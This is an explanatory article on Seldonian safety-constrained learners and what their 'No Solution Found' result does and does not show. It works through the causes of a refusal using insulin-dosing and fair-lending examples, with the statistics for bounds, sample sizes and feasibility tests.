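# How a safety-constrained learner should explain why it declined to act

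## What a failed safety check does and does not show

A safety-constrained learner is a machine learning system that returns a model or decision rule only if the result passes a safety test, which is a statistical or formal check that it meets stated requirements. If nothing passes, the learner returns nothing, and the existing procedure, called the baseline, normally stays in use. A clinic might use such a learner to adjust insulin doses, or a bank to revise its lending rules. When the learner declines, its operators will want to know why, and the patients or borrowers may too. They can't tell from the empty result alone, because several quite different situations produce it.

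The best-known design of this kind is the Seldonian framework, which Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues introduced in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) and named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the solution θ (a model or a policy) that scores best on some objective, such as accuracy. A developer who wants to rule out harmful behavior can add a penalty to that objective, but then has to guess how heavy the penalty should be. In the Seldonian framework the developer instead writes a function g that measures the undesirable behavior, so that g(θ) > 0 means θ misbehaves, and picks a small probability δ. The algorithm a, run on data D, must satisfy

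Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

This requirement is a behavioral constraint, and a developer may impose several, each with its own δ. The probability describes how results vary across data sets, since a particular solution θ either violates the constraint or does not. If δ is 0.05 and someone drew many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return a solution that violates the constraint. For a tumor classifier, g might be the share of malignant tumors it labels benign minus the maximum allowed share, such as 0.1%.

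Others have since built on the framework. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) lists extensions that include guarantees that hold when the population changes between training and deployment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same kind of test to models trained on human feedback.

### From data to "No Solution Found"

The University of Massachusetts tutorial *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* describes a basic Seldonian algorithm, which begins by splitting the data into candidate data and safety data. (The regression version in the 2019 paper uses 20% as candidate data and 80% as safety data.) An optimizer then uses the candidate data to pick one candidate solution, θc, that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the later safety test. To predict the test's outcome, the optimizer computes the bound that the test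 will use, but doubles the margin. The tutorial calls this doubling "a hack" and explains that without it, candidate selection tends to be overconfident, probably because the candidate solution overfits the candidate data.

The safety test uses only the safety data, which played no part in choosing θc. From m safety data points the algorithm computes m estimates of g(θc), takes their mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂, and forms an upper bound:

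U = μ̂ + (σ̂ / √m) · t(1−δ, m−1)

Here t(1−δ, m−1) is the 1−δ quantile of Student's t distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom. For at least a fraction 1−δ of possible draws of the safety data, the true g(θc) is at most U. The algorithm returns θc if U ≤ 0 for every constraint, and otherwise returns No Solution Found (NSF).

Suppose δ is 0.05 and the safety data give a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 data points, U is about +0.03, so the algorithm returns NSF. With 400 points and the same mean and standard deviation, U is about −0.01, so the algorithm returns the candidate.

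The t bound holds exactly only if the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation and needs only a known range for the data, but it tends to give much looser bounds, so the learner refuses to act more often.

A developer who uses the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for the framework, gets little information about why a run failed. According to Seldonian ML's *Tutorial C*, a failed run returns a flag set to False and the string "NSF". A separate call gives the upper bound for each constraint. A bound above zero means that the candidate failed the check for that constraint, but the bound alone doesn't show whether the candidate actually violates the constraint or there were too few safety data.

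### Why a refusal counts as safe

Thomas and colleagues allow an algorithm to return NSF because there may be too few data for any algorithm to meet the constraints, even with approximate bounds. An algorithm that had to return a model anyway would break its guarantee. They define g(NSF) ≤ 0, so a refusal never violates a constraint. An algorithm that returns NSF on every data set is therefore trivially Seldonian. Only the objective can penalize such an algorithm, so the designer has to use it to give the algorithm a low score and look for a better one.

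In *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (2019), Metevier, Giguere and colleagues present RobinHood, an algorithm that learns from logged records which action to take in each case, such as whether to approve a loan. They prove that if a fair solution exists, the probability that RobinHood returns NSF ("No Solution Found") goes to zero as the data grow.

g(NSF) ≤ 0 holds by definition, but whether a refusal is harmless depends on what happens after it. The definition works best where there is a baseline. In the 2019 paper's insulin application, the constraint compares the new dosing policy with the old one, so the old one satisfies it automatically. When the constraint is absolute, the existing method may violate it. If the clinic's present method misses 2% of malignant tumors and the ceiling is 0.1%, each NSF leaves that violation in place. Sometimes there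 is no fallback at all. A dispatcher with one ambulance and three emergency calls has to send it somewhere. Thomas and colleagues concede that their formulation may not be viable where some decision must be made. Metevier and colleagues leave the next step to the user, who may deploy a policy already known to be fair, or issue a warning and deploy nothing.

### Five ways to get the same answer

In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues include explaining NSF among their open questions. They ask how an algorithm could tell its user "do constraints appear to be conflicting, or is there just not enough data?" Metevier and colleagues wrote in the same year that an algorithm should indicate to the user when it cannot return a fair solution, whether because fairness criteria conflict or because there is too little data. RobinHood returns NSF in either case. NSF can also have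 other causes, and different causes call for different remedies.

The most familiar reason for a failed check is **insufficient data**. If a restaurant serves a new dish to ten people and none fall ill, it still cannot promise that fewer than one diner in a hundred will. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) tested a system that chooses between routine follow-up and more urgent care for skin lesions. The system made no serious errors on 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, but the upper bound on its error rate was 21.6%, well above the 5% limit they wanted to certify. The bound was that high largely because they corrected for testing many policies and groups at once, but even a single test at 95% confidence would give about 7%. With zero errors, the smallest number of cases that can pass is log η / log(1 − r), rounded up, where r is the permitted error rate and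 η is the error probability allotted to each test. For the skin-lesion data and a 5% limit, that is 199 cases. The developer needs more cases and can calculate this minimum before collecting any.

**Conflicting constraints** are requirements that the available solutions can meet separately but not together. A couple may find plenty of apartments near the station and plenty within their budget, but none that are both. Thomas and colleagues describe a model that predicts the aptitude of job applicants from two groups. The user wants the two groups to have similar mean predictions and similar mean prediction errors. Since an error is a prediction minus an outcome, the gap in mean predictions equals the gap in mean errors plus the gap in mean outcomes. In their example, the mean outcomes are 1 and −1, a gap of 2. If the mean errors differ by at most 0.1, the mean predictions must differ by at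 least 1.9. More data will only make the conflict clearer, so the developer has to loosen or drop a requirement.

An **infeasible specification** contains a requirement that the learner could not meet even if every other requirement were dropped. For example, a courier cannot cross the country in ten minutes, whatever else the customer gives up. The problem may be the requirement itself or the set of solutions the developer let the learner consider, since a richer class of models can sometimes meet a requirement that a simpler one cannot.

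A **failed search**, in which the algorithm declines to act although another candidate would have passed the safety check, is easier to overlook. The simple algorithm can fail this way because it tests one candidate and stops. Thomas and colleagues identify the search for that candidate as the main computational bottleneck, and they leave open whether testing several would work better in practice. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports a related problem with RobinHood, whose black-box optimizer is hard to apply to large data sets with many variables. When the search has failed, the developer needs a better optimizer and can leave the constraints as they are.

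Finally, there may be **no safe improvement on the baseline**. A commuter who already takes the quickest route that avoids the motorway won't find a better one by studying the map. A learner that may replace the baseline only with something safe and better should then decline, and nothing needs to be fixed. This happened in one of the 2019 paper's insulin simulations.

Too little data can also make compatible constraints appear to conflict, so the 2019 question's choice between conflict and scarcity is not always clear-cut. The example in Seldonian ML's tutorial asks for a model whose mean squared error is at most 2.0 and at least 1.25, which is possible. But each bound adds a margin for uncertainty, and a model can pass both tests only if the margin is no wider than half the gap, 0.375. The tutorial's run used 400 candidate data points and 600 safety data points, and the margin was about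 0.12. Margins shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so with about 60 safety data points hardly any model could pass both tests. A developer would then see two constraints that seem to exclude each other, although more data would fix the problem.

### Failing to certify is not proof of danger

The safety test treats the candidate as violating a constraint unless the data are strong enough to show otherwise. A failed test therefore does not confirm a violation. In the numerical example above, the 100 data points that led to NSF had a mean of −0.05, which is on the safe side of zero. Showing that the candidate violates the constraint would require a lower bound above zero, but the lower bound there is about −0.13. Even proof of a violation would apply only to this candidate, since the test does not examine any other solution.

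A failed check can still be evidence of danger, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often safe candidates fail. With δ at 0.05, a violating candidate fails at least 95% of the time. Suppose that violating and safe candidates are equally common before the test. If there is so little safety data that safe candidates fail 90% of the time, a failure raises the probability of a violation from 50% to only about 51%. If safe candidates fail just 5% of the time, a failure raises it to 95%. Readers therefore can't judge how strongly a failure suggests danger unless the explanation also reports the test's power, which is how often safe candidates pass.

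*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) offers some evidence of how often a safety check can fail even though the resulting policy is safe. Its method selects recorded runs of simulated robots, tries to certify that at most a quarter of the selected runs went over a cost budget, and trains a policy to imitate them. If certification fails, the method trains on a cautious selection anyway and marks it uncertified. It issued a certificate on four of fifteen tasks, but the policies for twelve tasks kept their average cost within budget. Those twelve included all four certified tasks, so eight of the eleven tasks without a certificate still produced a policy that met the budget on average.

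The comparison is less direct than it looks, because the certificate covers the training data and not the policy. The safety standard is also strict, since a run with a cost of 26 counts as wholly unsafe when the budget is 25. The policy that followed each of the other three refusals did go over budget, but so did a policy that imitated only the truly safe runs on the same task.

Haroon and Fleming also prove a result about when more labels can turn a refusal into a certificate. If even the cleanest available selection contains more than the permitted share of unsafe runs, the probability of a certificate never rises above δ, however many runs someone labels. If the strictest selection is clean enough, that probability approaches one as the labels come to cover the whole collection. Someone who sees only the refusal cannot tell which situation holds without further tests, such as those a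 lender might run on a policy it could not certify.

A label can obscure why a safety check failed as easily as a bare NSF can. Li and Yu mark a subgroup "insufficient evidence" whenever its bound exceeds the limit. That label fits the 42 carcinoma cases, but a subgroup with thousands of cases and a truly high error rate would also receive it.

### The developer and the affected person

Thomas and colleagues ask how to explain NSF to "the user", meaning the developer who sets the constraints and runs the learner to build something with it. A useful explanation includes the constraint that failed, the bound, and the number of safety data points used to compute it, and helps the developer choose between collecting data, changing a requirement and improving the search.

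A person subject to the system's decisions controls none of those things. A patient whose insulin settings stay the same needs to know which policy now sets the dose, whether anyone has found a danger in it, and whom to ask for a review. "The new policy failed its safety test" would be true, but it would probably leave the patient believing that someone had shown the new policy to be harmful. It could also sound like a finding about the patient, when the test may have concerned a whole population.

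Li and Yu print an output that shows how easily this could happen. For one image of a melanoma, their system recommends the urgent specialist pathway, then notes that the evidence for the melanoma subgroup is insufficient. The note is about whether the system's error rate across melanoma cases is within a 1% limit. A developer would read it as a reason to collect more cases, but a patient could easily mistake it for doubt about the diagnosis and put off seeing the specialist.

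## An insulin-dosing learner that gave one answer for two causes

People with type 1 diabetes make too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood, so they have to inject it. Too small a dose before a meal leaves blood sugar high, which does harm in the long run, and too large a dose can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The right dose differs from person to person, and in their 2019 paper Thomas and colleagues used a Seldonian algorithm to tune it for simulated patients. A physician would have seen the same output, NSF, for two different causes. Under one constraint, the algorithm returned NSF when it had too few days of data. Under another, it returned NSF when every available change either broke the constraint or made the treatment worse by the algorithm's own objective.

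### The dosing rule and its 27 alternatives

The simulated patient takes insulin before each meal according to a simple formula:

dose = (carbohydrates in the meal / CR) + (blood sugar − target) / CF

CR, the carbohydrate-to-insulin ratio, is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. CF, the correction factor, is how far one unit should lower blood sugar, in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). The target blood sugar is 108 mg/dL. If the patient is at 132 mg/dL and about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, with CR at 10 and CF at 12, the dose is 6 + 2 = 8 units. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 9 units.

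A physician has to guess CR and CF at first. Thomas and colleagues treat values from 5 to 50 for CR and from 1 to 31 for CF as reasonable. For adult#003, one of ten adults in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials, they suppose that the physician narrows these to 8.5–11 and 10–15. The narrowed range contains good settings, with CR near 10, and dangerous ones, with CR near 8.5, where low blood sugar is frequent. As a baseline, the patient uses a pair of values picked at random from this range each day. The learner can replace the physician's range with any of 27 narrower ones, each covering a quarter of its area. If the learner returns NSF, the physician's range stays in use.

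The objective scores every minute of the day by its squared distance from 108 mg/dL, and counts a low reading twice as heavily as an equally distant high one. Being 20 mg/dL too low therefore costs as much as being about 28 too high. The main behavioral constraint looks only at low readings. Let r₁ be the day's average of −(108 − blood sugar)²/1623, with readings of 108 or more counting as zero. For a narrower range θ, the constraint is

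g(θ) = E[r₁ | baseline] − E[r₁ | θ] ≤ 0,

so θ must not make low blood sugar worse than it is under the physician's range. The team set δ at 0.05.

With only 27 options, the learner can test them all on the same days instead of picking one candidate and holding back data to test it. It then returns the passing option with the best estimated objective. Each option's estimate comes mainly from the days whose settings happened to fall inside it, which is about a quarter of the total, or about 19 days out of 75. A rough model of the patient helps to reduce the noise. Testing many options makes it likelier that one passes by luck, so the algorithm divides δ by 28, for the 27 options and the baseline. This nearly doubles the margin for uncertainty in each bound, which makes refusals more common when there is little data. But because the algorithm tests every option, a failed search cannot be the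 reason for a refusal.

### When more days were enough

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials with the constraint on low blood sugar. The learner mostly returned NSF when it had only a few weeks of data, although it sometimes found a solution after a month. It often returned solutions from about 75 days, and always did by five months, though the supplement gives this last figure as "roughly 180 days", which is closer to six months. It did not return a range that increased low blood sugar in any trial.

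The early refusals were justified, because acting on so little data was risky. A version of the learner without the safety constraint always returned whichever range looked best. With little data, it often chose a range that increased low blood sugar, and it took about 75 days before at least 95% of its choices were safe. The constrained learner began returning solutions often at about the same point.

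A physician who knew that there was too little data would wait, but how long is harder to say. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, notes that specialists usually adjust CR and CF at follow-up visits every three to six months. By that standard, five months is an ordinary wait. But the Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* on diabetes reports a much longer one for adult#008, a patient in a different simulator. Over 100 trials, the learner found its first solutions at about 15 days but needed about 1,000 days, or nearly three years, to return one every time. That learner chose among many more ranges and set half the data aside for the safety test, so the two waits are not directly comparable. Still, a physician could not use the five months from one study as a deadline for another patient.

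Waiting also helps only if the patient's settings keep varying. If the physician responded to NSF by fixing CR and CF at one pair of values, the learner would gain data each day but learn nothing about the alternatives. The variation is also risky for the patient, because the physician's range includes the settings near a CR of 8.5. Under the baseline, adult#003 spends 1.02% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day, at or below 70 mg/dL, the threshold for low blood sugar.

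The wait also depends on how the constraint measures danger. In a further 32 trials, Thomas and colleagues replaced the score r₁ with the share of the day spent at or below 70 mg/dL. The learner still found solutions, but it needed more data. They think this is because r₁ responds to any reading below 108 mg/dL, while the simpler measure is zero for most of the day. So a physician with little data may be able to shorten the wait with a more sensitive measure of the same danger.

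### When a year of data changed nothing

The ranges that the learner returned in the main experiment reduced low blood sugar but often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not forbid. Thomas and colleagues therefore ran another 32 trials in which the constraint was instead that the share of the day at or above 180 mg/dL must not rise. The learner returned NSF on every trial, at every amount of data up to a year.

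The team then checked all 27 ranges and found that each would have either broken the constraint or lowered the objective. For this patient, formula and starting range, any change that reduced low blood sugar increased high blood sugar, and vice versa. Because the objective weighs lows more heavily, every change that improved it also increased the time spent with high blood sugar, which the constraint did not allow.

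There was only one constraint, and it conflicted with the objective. The specification was still feasible, because keeping the physician's range satisfied the constraint. The learner had been asked to improve the treatment in a way that its own measure of improvement ruled out, and leaving the treatment alone was the right result. Thomas and colleagues call this "ideal behavior".

The 2019 question about conflict or scarcity does not cover this case. Neither does UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, which gives two explanations of NSF: the user may have forbidden something that is impossible to avoid, or may have asked for high confidence with little data. A physician choosing between these explanations would have been wrong either way, because the undesirable behavior was easy to avoid by changing nothing, and more data would not have produced an improvement.

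It is unclear how the learner arrived at these refusals. The pseudocode in the supplement tests each option against the constraint alone, and uses the objective only to choose among those that pass. A range that gives more insulin, and so reduces high blood sugar while lowering the objective, should therefore have been eligible, yet the learner never returned one. Either the code for the experiment also rejected options that lowered the objective, or a year of data was not enough to certify any of these ranges. If the data fell short, the refusals had two causes at once, because the learner could not certify some options that looked harmless, and those options would have lowered the objective anyway.

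### The same constraint in other patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiments on all ten simulated adults without changing the starting range. For eight of them, the learner could not improve the objective without increasing time with high blood sugar, so it typically returned NSF under that constraint. (The footnote reporting this has "hypoglycemic", or low blood sugar, but it refers to the results for high blood sugar.) For the other two, an improvement was possible.

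The same constraint and the same 27 options can therefore lead to a permanent refusal in one patient and a temporary one in another. If the ten adults were typical, a physician who saw NSF under this constraint could start by assuming about an 80% chance that waiting would not help, and raise that estimate as the data grew. But the estimate would be a guess based on other patients, and it would depend on the starting range, which was a poor choice for some of the ten.

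A different initial range can remove the trade-off between low and high blood sugar. When the team gave adult#003 a worse initial range, with CR between 20 and 30 and CF between 5 and 10, the learner quickly found ranges that reduced both lows and highs. Reducing one therefore need not increase the other for this patient. The trade-off arose around the first range because that range was already fairly good. This experiment used the original constraint on low readings, so it does not show what would have happened under the constraint on high blood sugar.

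### What the physician loses with a bare NSF

If the data are too few, the physician should keep the constraint, keep varying the settings and run the learner again later. If the constraint conflicts with the objective, more data won't resolve the conflict. The physician can accept the current treatment as the best one that does not increase high blood sugar, or allow a small increase in return for fewer lows. When Thomas and colleagues tried a constraint that permits such trades, requiring only that the objective not get worse, the learner again returned solutions. They leave it to practitioners to decide how much of one harm to accept in order to reduce the other.

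The physician could also question the list of options. The check covered 27 ranges for one simple formula, and a better formula might avoid the trade-off. The supplement suggests several additions, such as accounting for insulin still active from earlier injections or adjusting the background dose that patients receive between meals.

In the 2017 version, Thomas and colleagues explain NSF as "I cannot do what was requested." That is true in both situations, so it doesn't help the physician tell them apart. A physician who mistakes a clash for a shortage of data will keep a patient on randomly varying doses, some of them bad, for a result that cannot come. The opposite mistake may lead the physician to loosen a constraint that the learner could have met a month later. This second mistake is probably more dangerous, because it gives up protection against low blood sugar for a result that waiting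 would have provided.

### Why the team could find the cause

Thomas and colleagues could identify the clash because they had a simulator and only 27 options to check. They simulated 500 days of treatment to estimate the effect of each range the learner returned. At that rate, checking all 27 options on one real patient would take 13,500 days, or about 37 years. It would also mean deliberately trying the settings that cause frequent low blood sugar, which the safety test is meant to prevent.

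Even a simulator would not be enough if there were too many options to check. In the Seldonian Toolkit version, the learner can place its narrower range anywhere inside the physician's, so nobody could check every option. The same would be true of a neural network that set the dose. The learner in the 2019 study also could not use the simulator to check options, and worked from at most a year of daily data from one patient. A physician treating a real patient, or a lender with only records of past loans, would likewise have to look for the cause of a refusal in the data that led to it.

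## A lending policy that could not be certified as fair

A lender's records describe past applicants, the lender's decisions, and whether those who got loans repaid them. When a learner such as RobinHood returns NSF ("No Solution Found"), a lender with enough of these records can show that the proposed policy is unfair, or estimate how many more records it would need to show that the policy is fair. It can also test whether any fair policy exists, but that test is seldom conclusive unless there are few policies to check.

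### What the loan experiment could show

Metevier and colleagues tried RobinHood on the German credit data, a public set of 1,000 loan applications. The learner had to choose which applicants to approve. In one version the constraint was statistical parity, which limits the gap between the approval rates of men and women:

g(θ) = |approval rate for men − approval rate for women| − 0.23

A policy could therefore approve 70% of men and 50% of women and still count as fair. The team ran 50 trials, with training sets of 90 to 400 applications, and kept 600 for evaluation. RobinHood used 40% of its training data to choose a candidate and 60% for the safety test. Another experiment compared the two approval rates as a ratio, with a tolerance of 0.8. There, RobinHood returned policies "given a reasonable amount of data", as Metevier and colleagues put it, and kept its rate of unfair policies acceptable.

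Two comparison algorithms help explain the refusals. Offset Tree ignores fairness, and NaïveFairBandit looks for fair policies but skips the safety test, so neither can return NSF. Under statistical parity, both soon began returning policies that met the constraint. Fair policies were evidently easy to find, and RobinHood's difficulty on small samples was in proving them fair.

RobinHood bounds each group's approval rate separately and adds the two margins. About three in ten applicants in the data are women, so with 90 training records the safety test has about 17 women and 37 men. By a rough calculation using Student's t, the margins for a policy that approves half of each group add up to about 0.42, so that policy would fail a limit of 0.23 even if the observed gap were zero. With 400 records the margins add up to about 0.19, and the policy passes if the observed gap is below 0.04.

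A refusal in this experiment also could not have meant that fairness was impossible. A lender that approves everyone has no gap, so at least one fair policy exists whatever the data. Real lenders would rule that policy out, for instance by adding a constraint that losses must not rise. Once they do, they can no longer assume that some policy meets every constraint.

In another of RobinHood's experiments, the team deliberately made one of three tutorials unfair. The tutorials taught people an invented operation, A$B, which divides A by 10, rounds up, and multiplies the result by B, so 16$4 is 8. The unfair tutorial gave men the correct definition and women a wrong one. The experimenters knew where the unfairness came from and that a policy could avoid it by never choosing that tutorial, but a lender has to work without such knowledge.

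### Three verdicts on one candidate

RobinHood computes a lower and an upper bound on g for each constraint, but its safety test uses only the upper bound. A lender that kept both could, without extra computation, distinguish a candidate that is probably unfair from one for which there is too little evidence to judge.

Suppose the lender has 400 safety points, each of which gives an estimate of g. A point might be a pair of applicants, one man and one woman. The estimates have a standard deviation of 0.30, and δ is 0.05. The margin is then 0.30/√400 × 1.65, or about 0.025, and the verdict depends on the mean:

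| Mean of g | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict on this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | −0.065 | −0.015 | Certified |
| −0.02 | −0.045 | 0.005 | Undecided |
| 0.01 | −0.015 | 0.035 | Undecided, but unpromising |
| 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.065 | Refuted |

RobinHood would return NSF for every row except the top one. When the mean is 0.04, the lender has good evidence that the candidate breaks the constraint, and more data would probably confirm it. A candidate with a mean of −0.02 looks fair but narrowly misses certification.

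A mean of 0.01 is harder to act on. A candidate exactly at the limit would produce a mean at least this high about one time in four, so this one may still be fair. But the best estimate is that it is unfair, so the lender would do better to look for another candidate than to pay for more data on this one.

The lower bound has its own error rate, since a fair candidate will be on the wrong side of it up to 5% of the time. The lender does not have to split δ between the two bounds, because a candidate is either fair or unfair and the lender can make only one of the two mistakes about it.

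### How many more records?

For the candidate with a mean of −0.02, the lender can estimate how much data would be enough. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of points, m. It equals 0.02 when

m ≈ (1.645 × 0.30 / 0.02)² ≈ 610.

With 610 points the expected upper bound is zero. The actual bound is about as likely to land above zero as below it, so the candidate has only an even chance of passing. To raise the chance to 80%, the lender adds 0.84, the 80th percentile of the standard normal distribution:

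m ≈ ((1.645 + 0.84) × 0.30 / 0.02)² ≈ 1,390.

These should be fresh points, because the first 400 have already influenced the decision to test again.

The calculation also assumes that the true value of g is −0.02, although the estimate has a standard error of 0.015. If the true value is −0.01, an 80% chance requires nearly 5,600 points. If it is above zero, more data will only make the failure clearer. A lender that gains 100 usable points a month might therefore wait 14 months, more than four years, or forever. An explanation that gave only the 1,390 figure would hide this uncertainty.

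The number also depends on the method. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways of losing statistical power. Splitting the data leaves fewer points for the test, and a policy that looks safe on one part often fails on the other. Testing every policy on all the data requires a large correction when there are many policies. The paper's method limits how much the data can influence which policies are shortlisted, then tests the shortlist on the full data set, with a correction for the remaining influence.

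Cho and colleagues report detecting acceptable policies up to 300% more often than standard approaches do, using data about which customers should get text messages. "Insufficient data" can therefore mean that there are too few data for one particular test. A lender could avoid a long wait by using a more efficient test, provided that it chooses the test before seeing the result.

### Ruling out every policy

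A lender that has shown one candidate policy to be unfair has learned little about the others. The optimizer chose that candidate partly for its profit, and a slightly less profitable policy might be fair.

RobinHood's search can also help explain why no policy was certified. If a policy looks likely to pass the safety test, the search scores it by its estimated reward. Every other policy scores below these, and its score falls further the more its predicted bounds exceed zero. If the final candidate was predicted to fail, the search had found no policy that looked likely to pass. The cause could be too little candidate data, a weak optimizer or constraints that no policy meets. If the final candidate was predicted to pass, the candidate data probably made it look fairer than it was, or it failed the safety test by chance.

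To show that no policy satisfies every constraint, the lender needs evidence against each policy. Suppose there are k constraints. For each policy θ and each constraint i, the lender computes a lower bound Lᵢ(θ) that exceeds the true gᵢ(θ) with probability at most δ/k. It declares that no solution exists only if every policy has at least one constraint with Lᵢ(θ) > 0.

Suppose a fair policy θ* does exist, so that gᵢ(θ*) ≤ 0 for every constraint. The lender can wrongly make this declaration only if it has ruled out θ*, which requires at least one of the lower bounds for θ* to be above zero, and hence above the true value. Each of the k bounds has at most a δ/k chance of exceeding its true value, so the chance of a wrong declaration is at most δ.

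The lender does not need a smaller δ when there are more policies, because a false declaration that no solution exists requires an error about one particular policy, θ*, even though the lender doesn't know which policy that is. The insulin learner had to use a much smaller δ for each option because any of them could have passed by luck. The lender can also use all its data for this test, including the candidate data, because θ* does not depend on the data.

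Metevier and colleagues also apply this reasoning to an imagined personal finance course for people in Maryland and Mississippi, where average incomes are far apart. It would be unreasonable to demand equal incomes afterward, so they compare each state's result with the best that any policy could achieve there. Their upper bound on that best result is the highest of the upper bounds for all policies. They prove that the chance of error stays at δ regardless of the number of policies, because this bound can fail only if the bound for the best policy fails.

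A declaration that no solution exists applies only to the policies the developer allowed the learner to consider. If one constraint rules out all of them, the specification is infeasible. If different policies fail different constraints, the requirements may conflict, but the lender would still have to find out which ones.

### Why the test seldom reaches a verdict

The lender has to find the policy hardest to rule out and show that even this one has a lower bound above zero. With 27 options, it can check each one. For some simple models, a solver can prove that it has found that policy. For most others, a search may find a policy that blocks the declaration, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

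A poor search is also more dangerous here than in ordinary use. Ordinarily, if RobinHood's optimizer misses a good candidate, it returns an unnecessary NSF and the baseline stays in place. But a lender whose search misses the only fair policy may wrongly announce that fairness is impossible and loosen its constraint. The limit of δ does not cover that mistake, because it applies only if the lender has examined every policy.

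Even a perfect search may not be enough, because the lender has to refute every policy. Suppose there are 27 policies, each with a true g of 0.04, and the lender has 400 points per policy with a standard deviation of 0.30. It would refute any given policy about 85% of the time, but if the estimates were independent, it would refute all 27 only about 1% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 920 points per policy. Estimates that share data tend to rise and fall together, which makes the task easier, but a rich class of models contains far more than 27 policies.

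Policies that differ sharply from past practice are the hardest to certify as fair. To estimate what such a policy would have done, a learner gives more weight to past cases whose decisions the new policy would be likely to make. *Beyond Prediction*, a 2025 conference paper by Weber, Metevier and colleagues, describes a learner called THEIA that does this to predict how a classifier's decisions will later affect people. If the new policy favors decisions that were rare in the past, a few records get very large weights and the bounds on the estimate become wide.

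This is a useful safeguard for Weber and colleagues, because policies with wide bounds fail THEIA's test. But the same wide bounds are an obstacle for a lender trying to show that no solution exists, because it has to rule out every policy. The lender could instead claim only that no policy close to its present one is fair.

### Why a very large data set does not settle it

Under RobinHood's consistency theorem, if a fair policy exists, the probability of NSF goes to zero as the data grow. A lender that keeps getting NSF with a very large data set might therefore seem justified in concluding that no fair policy exists.

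The theorem assumes that some policy is fair by a margin, that the estimates and bounds converge on the true values, and that a smoothness condition holds, so that similar policies usually get similar estimates. Under these assumptions, Metevier and colleagues show that with enough data the search stops choosing policies that are unfair or barely fair. The upper bound for the policy it chooses then falls below zero, and the policy passes. The proof also assumes that the search finds its best-scoring policy, which a real optimizer may fail to do.

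But the theorem gives no rate, so the lender cannot use it to work out how much data is enough. Suppose the only fair policies have a g of −0.001, again with a standard deviation of 0.30. With 10,000 safety points, such a policy would pass less than 10% of the time, and the lender would need about 556,000 for an 80% chance of passing. At any sample size, a fair policy can be close enough to the limit to fail almost 95% of the time. So NSF at any fixed sample size does not rule out a fair policy.

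The lender can get a more limited answer by deciding in advance what margin matters. With 1,390 safety points, a policy with a g of −0.02 passes about 80% of the time. If a good search still ends in NSF, that is some evidence that no policy is fair by that much, though weaker evidence if the search might have missed one.

### Testing by experiment

A lender could also collect data to find out whether a fair policy exists. Researchers study this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees a noisy result only for the option it picked. *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for bandits with constraints had assumed that some option meets all the constraints, and it introduces a test of that assumption.

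In their setting an action x is a list of d numbers, and each constraint gives it a score that depends linearly on those numbers. An action is acceptable if all its scores are at least zero. (This reverses the sign of g, where lower is better.) Each action has a worst score, and the highest of these worst scores is the signal level:

Γ = maxₓ minᵢ (Ax)ᵢ

Here A is the unknown matrix that turns actions into scores. If Γ is positive, at least one action meets every constraint. If Γ is negative, every action misses some constraint by at least |Γ|.

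In each round, the test works out which matrices A are plausible given the results so far. It picks the action that would do best under the most favorable of these, and the constraint on which that action looks weakest. It then tries the action and adds the observed score on that constraint to a running total. If an acceptable action exists, these choices lead toward good actions and the total rises. If none exists, even the most promising actions keep scoring below zero on some constraint, and the total falls. The test stops once the total is too far from zero for noise and early mistakes to explain, and its verdict is wrong with probability at most δ.

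Gangrade and colleagues prove that the average number of rounds is at most about d²/Γ², apart from logarithmic factors, and that any reliable test takes at least about d/Γ² rounds on some problems. Adding constraints increases the number of rounds only slightly, but halving the signal level Γ roughly quadruples it, as in the lender's projection.

Proving that no arm is acceptable generally takes more samples than proving that one is. With a finite number of arms and a very small δ, the number of samples needed to confirm that a good arm exists depends mainly on how good the best arm is. To show that no arm is good, the test has to gather evidence against each of them, so 27 equally bad arms take 27 times as many samples as one. Gangrade and colleagues add that for ordinary values of δ, confirming that a good arm exists can also take many samples, because the test first has to find the one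 good arm among many.

The simulations used two constraints and up to ten dimensions, with 50 runs for each setting. The test never gave a wrong verdict, although δ allowed a 10% error rate, which suggests that it runs longer than necessary. A shortcut that stops as soon as one action is clearly acceptable typically needed less than a tenth as many rounds. It works only when an acceptable action exists, so it can't speed up a proof that none does.

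Here too, finding the most optimistic action exactly is computationally intractable in general, even with one constraint. The simulations used an approximation that checks (2d)ᵐ cases for m constraints in d dimensions. With ten dimensions, that is 400 cases for two constraints and 3.2 million for five.

*Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (Cai and Kandasamy, 2025) studies a version of the problem in which the experimenter can check each requirement separately. For example, a chemist can measure a drug's toxicity without measuring its potency. The algorithm looks for the best acceptable arm and can also report that there is none. The chemist can reject a drug after finding one failed requirement, but has to check every requirement before accepting it.

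When no arm is acceptable, the minimum number of samples needed to establish this is proportional to the sum of 1/v² over the arms, where v is the amount by which an arm breaks its most badly violated constraint. If v is 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for three drugs, they contribute 25, 100 and 400 to the sum, so the drug closest to passing accounts for about three quarters of the samples. The chemist also gets a useful explanation, because the record includes a failed requirement for each drug.

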